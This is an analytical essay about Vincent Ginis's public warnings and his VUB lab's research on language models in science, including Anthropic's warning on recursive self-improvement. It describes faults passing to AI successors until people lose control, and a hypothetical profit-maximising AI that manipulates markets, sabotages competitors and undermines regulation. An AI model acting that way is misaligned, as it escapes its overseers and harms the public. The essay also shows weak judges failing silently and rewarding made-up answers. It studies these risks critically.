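Sixteen months after the Paris summit, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It warns that people could lose control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. In the full form, an AI designs and develops the next one without people. Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A month earlier Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

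Much of their evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. Anthropic also tests every model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

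Claude has also done research with less guidance. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, with computing costs of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

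Claude's main weakness is judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

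Another of their figures looks less dramatic on inspection. They write that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling every four months instead of every seven, and give three examples: four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. This is a 22-fold rise followed by an eightfold one, so the examples by themselves show growth slowing down. (The trend rests on more models than these three.)

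The remaining human share matters because of Amdahl's law, which Favaro and Clark borrow from computing. If people keep doing a share h of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With h = 10% and s = 50, the factor is about 8.5, and it stays below 10 however fast the AI becomes. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If h falls to zero, the limit disappears. The pace of progress then depends on computing power and the discovery of better methods, and each new system can speed up work on the next.

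Favaro and Clark fear that small faults would grow as AI improves itself. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. If such a model builds its successor, the fault may pass to the new model and become more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control. They also think the models might be good enough to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to stop.

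The Flemish public broadcaster VRT invited Ginis to discuss the warning on its programme VRT NWS Laat. According to his lab's summary, he explained why AI that improves itself would cross a new threshold for safety, and urged governments and researchers to govern the most advanced models carefully. "Threshold" reasonably describes the point at which h reaches zero, but governments would be unwise to wait for it. Favaro and Clark think it most likely that people will still set the direction while AI does most of the work, and they expect even that to make mass surveillance and personalised manipulation much easier.

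Favaro and Clark want the option of a pause. Some of the press reported that Anthropic wanted the pause itself, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or stop if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They note that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Racing states face the same problem, which here also involves companies.

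Anthropic had a commercial interest in the warning, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a warning about AI's power also advertises the technology. Scientific American pointed out that the company was calling for brakes in a race in which it was a front-runner. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, published a criticism that Anthropic had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

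### AI companies as national assets

The clearest support for Ginis's prediction came on 12 June 2026, eight days after the warning, when the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched them off for all customers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but it believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration, which revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

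Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken responded in De Standaard, rejecting the popular conclusion that Europe must build its own top model. They consider this impossible. Companies with the best models use them to develop better ones and so extend their lead, which the three believe is why Meta, Microsoft and xAI struggle to keep up. The necessary chips are also scarce, and a government that keeps its best AI for its own citizens is unlikely to sell others the means to train a rival.

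They recommend "mutual dependence" instead. Europe should negotiate guaranteed access to American models, run them on computers in Europe, test their safety jointly with the Americans and agree on emergency procedures that don't suddenly exclude allies. To give the United States a reason to keep such a deal, Europe should use existing strengths such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing the most advanced chips, and the Leuven research centre Imec. It should also become stronger in energy and computing power.

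This is far more concrete than "look up", but it fits poorly with the Paris column. In 2025 Ginis objected to governments treating AI companies as national assets. Now he and his colleagues take that for granted and advise Europe on how to bargain. They treat safety as one item in the bargain and mention China only as a competitor that has fallen behind, though no general slowdown would work without it. They also don't discuss models that anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months, but Washington cannot switch off copies running in Brussels.

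The June order only partly fits Ginis's prediction. It was opaque, but he expected governments to regulate their national champions less, and here a government abruptly intervened against its own. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026) reports that earlier that month President Trump had only asked companies to submit their best models for cybersecurity tests before release.

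His pessimism about cooperation between countries has held up better. Anthropic conceded in its June warning that nobody had yet built the means to verify a slowdown, or a wider process for deciding on one. The company added that the inspection systems for earlier arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build.

### Lauwaert and Coeckelbergh

Two Flemish-born philosophers have written about the same dangers at greater length. Lode Lauwaert (2025), in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* ("What nobody tells us, not even ChatGPT"), devotes chapters to the AI race, concentrated power and superintelligence. He supplies some of the explanation missing from the Paris column. In an imagined conversation, a company tells a very capable system to maximise profit and gradually gives it more freedom. The system finds legal ways to manipulate markets, quietly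 sabotages competitors and undermines regulation. It does these things because they are effective steps towards the goal it was given, not out of ill will.

Lauwaert calls himself a techno-optimist and does not want to halt AI development altogether. But he thinks people in what he calls the "ethics bubble", often philosophers, have drawn attention away from the largest risks by concentrating on discrimination, transparency and disinformation. Mazijn and Ginis's 2022 column was about the first two, and Ginis's 2025 list of dangers includes the third. Ginis has added the larger risks to his earlier concerns without calling those concerns a distraction. This seems the better approach, because the question of who can check an opaque system is much the same whether it rejects job applicants or runs a company.

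Lauwaert argues that because technology without AI has done great damage, it is reasonable to expect catastrophes from technology with AI. This argument is too quick, since it would apply to almost any invention. His example of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, also has a hopeful side, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out.

Mark Coeckelbergh, who was born in Leuven and teaches at the University of Vienna, is more worried about the people who own AI. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an April 2026 interview with Hulstaert for the weekly Knack, he said that a few billionaires largely determine what the future looks like, without democratic control. He deliberately uses "technofascism" as a rhetorical term for the way AI can strengthen surveillance, propaganda and hostility between groups while people feel they are choosing freely.

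Ginis sees states taking control of AI companies, while Coeckelbergh sees the companies gaining power over states. The June order supports Ginis's view, since one letter was enough to make Anthropic switch off its best product. Coeckelbergh could answer that American politics depends heavily on private money, so the line between state and corporate power is not very clear.

They also disagree about Europe. Coeckelbergh wants it to lose its inferiority complex and develop its own technology to high ethical standards, but he adds that this technology must be a credible alternative. Ginis and his colleagues argue only that Europe can't match the very best models. A somewhat weaker model might satisfy Coeckelbergh for most public services, but it would do little for a European company competing with an American one that has the best model.

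Since February 2026 Coeckelbergh has sat on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to do for AI roughly what the UN's climate panel does for the climate. The signatories at the Paris summit had reaffirmed their commitment to set it up. Its members may not discuss military uses of AI, a restriction that Coeckelbergh has criticised within the panel.

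## His group's research on language models in science

Ginis's columns rely mostly on other people's evidence. His own group, the Data Analytics Lab, works on narrower questions, such as what happens when scientists let language models choose references, mark answers or clean data. Much of this work is relevant to things he has said in public, though none of it is about catastrophes.

### Which papers a language model cites

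Scientists cite famous papers partly because other scientists cite them, a pattern known as the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They took 166 machine-learning papers, all posted online after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 ended, and removed the reference lists. They gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction, with each citation replaced by a number, and asked it to suggest the missing references. GPT-4 could not search the web, so it had to rely on what it had retained from training.

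About 64% of the references the model suggested existed. When the researchers pointed out the invented ones and asked for replacements, the share rose to roughly 86%. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than those the human authors had chosen. Differences in age, title length, number of authors or place of publication did not explain the gap. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias.

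Where GPT-4 invented a reference, the human authors had tended to cite a less famous paper. The title of a famous paper appears many times in the training text and that of an obscure one perhaps twice, so the model can reproduce only the famous one accurately. The bias may therefore come more from memory than from any judgement of quality.

The group repeated the experiment on 10,000 papers from all fields in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, journal, year and abstract and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper had. Of the almost 275,000 suggestions, only 43% matched a record in the database, though the matching was strict and probably missed some that exist. Over 60% of the matched references were among the 1% most cited papers of their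 field and year, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

The check itself could produce this gap, because only famous references would pass if GPT-4o garbled the obscure ones. So the researchers also compared the references that passed with an equal number of the most cited papers from each human list, and the gap remained.

The suggestions were also about as relevant as the human references, judging by how close their titles were in meaning to the paper's subject. Fewer than 9% of the suggested references that exist appeared in the paper's own list, so GPT-4o was not simply reproducing that list. It also suggested fewer of the authors' own earlier papers, which many readers would count as an improvement.

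Other researchers have since found similar results. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology. The models cited popular papers too often, cited work from further outside the authors' circle of collaborators, and were less likely than people to cite a paper in order to criticise it.

### How the bias could feed on itself

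Suppose a researcher asks a model for references, checks that they exist and cites them. Databases count the new citations, and search engines that rank by citations move the cited papers up, so people who never use AI also see them first. The researcher's paper then becomes part of the next model's training text, where the famous titles appear even more often.

A simple formula shows when this gets out of hand. If papers A and B have a and b citations, let the chance that A rather than B receives the next one be

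$$P(A) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{a^{\gamma} + b^{\gamma}}$$

With γ = 1, a paper with 100 citations is chosen over one with 10 about 91% of the time. That equals its share of their combined citations, so on average the share stays the same. With γ = 1.2, an invented value for a slightly stronger preference for highly cited papers, it is chosen 94% of the time. Its share then grows, which increases its advantage in the next round.

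Ginis's VUB staff page, *Vincent Ginis*, lists making academics more aware of algorithmic feedback loops and Goodhart's law among his aims. Citation counts are a standard example of a measure that fails once people aim at it. They were informative when a citation usually meant that someone had read a paper and found it useful. Once universities and funders reward high counts, authors have a reason to cite themselves and their friends.

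Language models add a slightly different problem, because they make citations a worse measure even when nobody is trying to game them. A citation may now show only that a title was common in the training text. Goodhart's law would apply in the strict sense if authors started writing for the models. They could easily shorten their titles, for example, because the references GPT-4o suggested had shorter titles than the human references.

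Neither of the group's studies follows citations over time, so the loop remains a prediction. Both also turned off web search, which many people now use with a model. But there is good evidence that some authors copy references without looking at them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited work that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A real, famous reference that is barely relevant is harder to spot than an invented one.

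### Does longer reasoning help?

Ginis counts reasoning among the abilities that make today's systems AGI. Before they answer, reasoning models write out their working in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every token takes computing power, so it matters whether newer models score higher because they reason better or only because they reason longer. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (2025), Ballon, Algaba and Ginis compared OpenAI's o1-mini with its successor o3-mini on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems.

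On its medium setting, o3-mini solved more problems than o1-mini without using more tokens on the ones it got right. The high setting raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more, but used roughly twice as many tokens or more, even on problems the medium setting could already solve.

Each model made more mistakes when it reasoned for longer. Among problems of similar difficulty and subject, accuracy fell with every extra 1,000 tokens by 3.2 points for o1-mini, 2.0 for o3-mini on its medium setting and 0.8 on high. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may keep going on problems they can't solve, or that a longer chain of steps has more places to go wrong. Their data cannot separate these explanations, so they don't show that cutting the reasoning short would help.

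A program called Omni-Judge had marked all these answers. A year later, the group found that it was not up to the job.

### When the examiner is weaker than the candidate

For *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician went through all of Omni-MATH by hand, edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a language model cannot mark by comparing an answer with the official one. Most of those 247 needed a picture or asked for a proof or an estimate. Five models then answered the other 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge, an inexpensive language model that makes this comparison, and the more capable GPT-5 mini both marked the answers.

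| Model | Score according to Omni-Judge | Score according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the judge moved Gemini from third place to first. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians checked 100 of these. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disputes they checked, excluding those over faulty problems. This rate applies only to disputed answers, and the two judges agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers.

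One of the disputes was about a closed cone containing some water. The water is 1 inch deep when the cone stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it stands on its point. How tall is the cone? The volume of a cone grows with the cube of its height. If the height is h, the water fills the whole cone except for a small one of height h − 1 at the top, and after turning it fills a cone of height 2. So

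$$h^3 - (h-1)^3 = 2^3, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad h = \frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6} \approx 2.1$$

GPT-5 gave this answer. The official answer was ½ + √93/6, which is the same number with the fraction split in two. Omni-Judge marked GPT-5 wrong, and its explanation cited a mistake in how GPT-5 handled the equations.

Such errors do more than lower everyone's score. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the judge rejects a share r of its right answers and accepts a share w of its wrong ones, the measured score is

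$$a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

The published figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 of GPT-5's answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini judged correctly each time, Omni-Judge rejects about 5% of correct answers (r) and accepts about 23% of wrong ones (w). A perfect model would then score 95%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would be measured as about 7.

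The errors also lowered some models' scores more than others. Gemini's score from Omni-Judge was 3 points lower than its score from GPT-5 mini on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. This fits the paper's title, but Kimi's result does not. Kimi was the second-best model by GPT-5 mini's grading and lost nothing overall, while Claude, the weakest of the five, lost more than 4 points. The way a model writes its answers may affect the size of the error as much as how good the model is.

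A better judge doesn't help when the official answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer lists four pairs, which are (1, 2), (1, 3) and their reverses. GPT-5 described an infinite family, which includes 2 and 9, since 85 divided by 17 is 5. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the official answer and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for a bad reason.

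For now, choosing a strong judge may solve much of the problem. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers had models judge answers in pairs, and the choice of judge among the three strongest available models made little difference.

The result also weakens part of the o3-mini study, because the high setting's 4-point advantage is smaller than the 6.5 points Gemini gained from a change of judge.

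### Errors in the scientific record

Researchers who study science now use software to process large numbers of abstracts, the summaries at the start of papers. Many use OpenAlex, a free database of more than 250 million works. In *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026) examined a random sample of 10,000 English-language journal articles. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the abstracts, and it found problems in 12% of them. Some contained only a conclusion, while others contained a website's menu, the name of an uploaded file or, in one case, an apology for reversing two authors' names.

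The "one in eight" figure depends a good deal on what counts as an abstract. Two people and two AI systems first classified 1,000 texts separately, and one person rejected 7% while the other rejected 23%. The two people then resolved their disagreements and turned the results into rules for Claude. On the same texts, Claude's classifications matched theirs 96% of the time, but it rejected 30 good abstracts and accepted 10 bad ones. Correcting for these errors across the full sample gives about 10.6%, or roughly one in nine. Kim and colleagues expect more errors among the records they left out, such as uncited papers and those in other languages.

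The errors are also more common in older papers. Claude rejected 20.5% of abstracts from before 2000 and 6.5% of those from 2020 onwards. Anyone who uses these abstracts to study changes in science may therefore be partly measuring improvements in data entry.

The group has made a similar argument about the reported decline of "disruptive" science, meaning work that makes earlier work obsolete. The title of its 2024 preprint called errors in the data "the hidden drivers" of the decline. When Nature published the work in August 2026, the title said only that they "can partially drive" it, according to the VUB's publication list.

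### Marking students and catching them

Supervised tests on paper have become more attractive because AI can do homework, but they have to be marked. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) tried using GPT-5.1 to mark handwritten tests in two mathematics courses at the VUB. The model received a picture of each answer, without the student's name, along with a worked solution and a marking scheme. It marked every answer five times, and a human marker then accepted or changed the highest mark.

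Six markers worked 23% faster this way than without AI. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 41%, and the paper's introduction gives 16%. The timing also leaves out the work of writing marking schemes that a model can't misread. An early scheme gave points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one irrelevant to the problem.

GPT-5.1's marks usually differed from a human's by about as much as two humans' marks differed from each other. But in about 3% of cases, the difference was larger than any between two humans. The researchers found no automatic check that reliably caught these cases, so a person still has to look at every mark. That person sees GPT-5.1's mark first, and the results suggest that markers drift towards it, which makes the agreement look closer than it is and weakens the check.

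This looks much more like the automation of "bundles of tasks", which Ginis also predicts, than of the person performing them.

Universities can also let students write at home and try to detect AI afterwards. In a 2026 article for the newspaper De Morgen, the journalist Jorn Lelong describes how unreliable this can be. Sam Illingworth, a British professor, ran the opening pages of *Moby Dick*, published in 1851, through a detector, which classified 44% of the text as AI-assisted. Detectors vary widely in accuracy. The makers of Pangram say their detector is wrong once in 10,000 cases. At a university with 5,000 honest essays a year, that would mean one false accusation every two years, while a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest work would lead to 50 a year.

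Anthropic has begun to watermark Claude's texts with a pattern in word choice that only a machine can read. Ginis says universities should avoid training students to rephrase their texts until the watermark is gone. This is Goodhart's law again, with the detector as the target. He thinks teachers can't judge what a student has learned from the finished text alone. He says they should also look at logs and transcripts of the work process and test whether the student has mastered the material, which he calls an improvement on the past.

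Students could start gaming logs too, since they can ask AI for a convincing set of rough drafts. Supervised tests are much harder to fake, and quicker marking would let teachers set more of them.

### AI as a co-researcher

In the VUB interview, Ginis says that scientists formed a hypothesis in 2015 about how certain genes affect a disease and worked on it for ten years without publishing anything. He says Google then gave the problem to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which arrived at the same hypothesis in less than three days. He concludes that scientists can use AGI as a co-researcher.

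He names neither the scientists nor the disease, and he does not say what Gemini had been given to work with. This matters because a hypothesis can be unpublished while most of the clues to it are in print, perhaps in earlier papers by the same people. It also matters whether Gemini offered one hypothesis or twenty, from which the scientists picked out their own. Even if every detail is right, the story is only about having an idea, and much of a decade's research goes into finding the right question and then doing the experiments that test the answer.

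Ginis's examples from his own work are less spectacular and easier to accept. He uses AI to follow papers outside his field, such as those of a VUB colleague who studies cancer. He was also using ChatGPT to explore whether an unexplained finding about the human brain could be restated as a question about AI, where the mechanism might be easier to find. In February 2026 he and four colleagues posted a case study of working on a mathematical proof with ChatGPT-5.2.

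### Checking AI with AI

None of these studies tests whether AI could escape human control, undermine an election or put millions out of work. The study of judges comes closest to a danger on Ginis's list, AI making decisions people no longer understand, because it shows how checking can fail without anyone noticing.

Omni-MATH contains 61 problems that originally came with a picture. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly replied that it could not solve the problem without the missing information. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. A developer who trained a model to score well with these judges would unintentionally reward it for making up the missing information.

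Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. There is an official answer, and experts can usually settle a dispute by proof. Someone deciding whether an AI's business plan or its design for a successor is safe has neither. Even in mathematics, the two experts needed help with some of the harder disputes over GPT-5's answers, and they consulted a panel of five language models that included GPT-5 itself.
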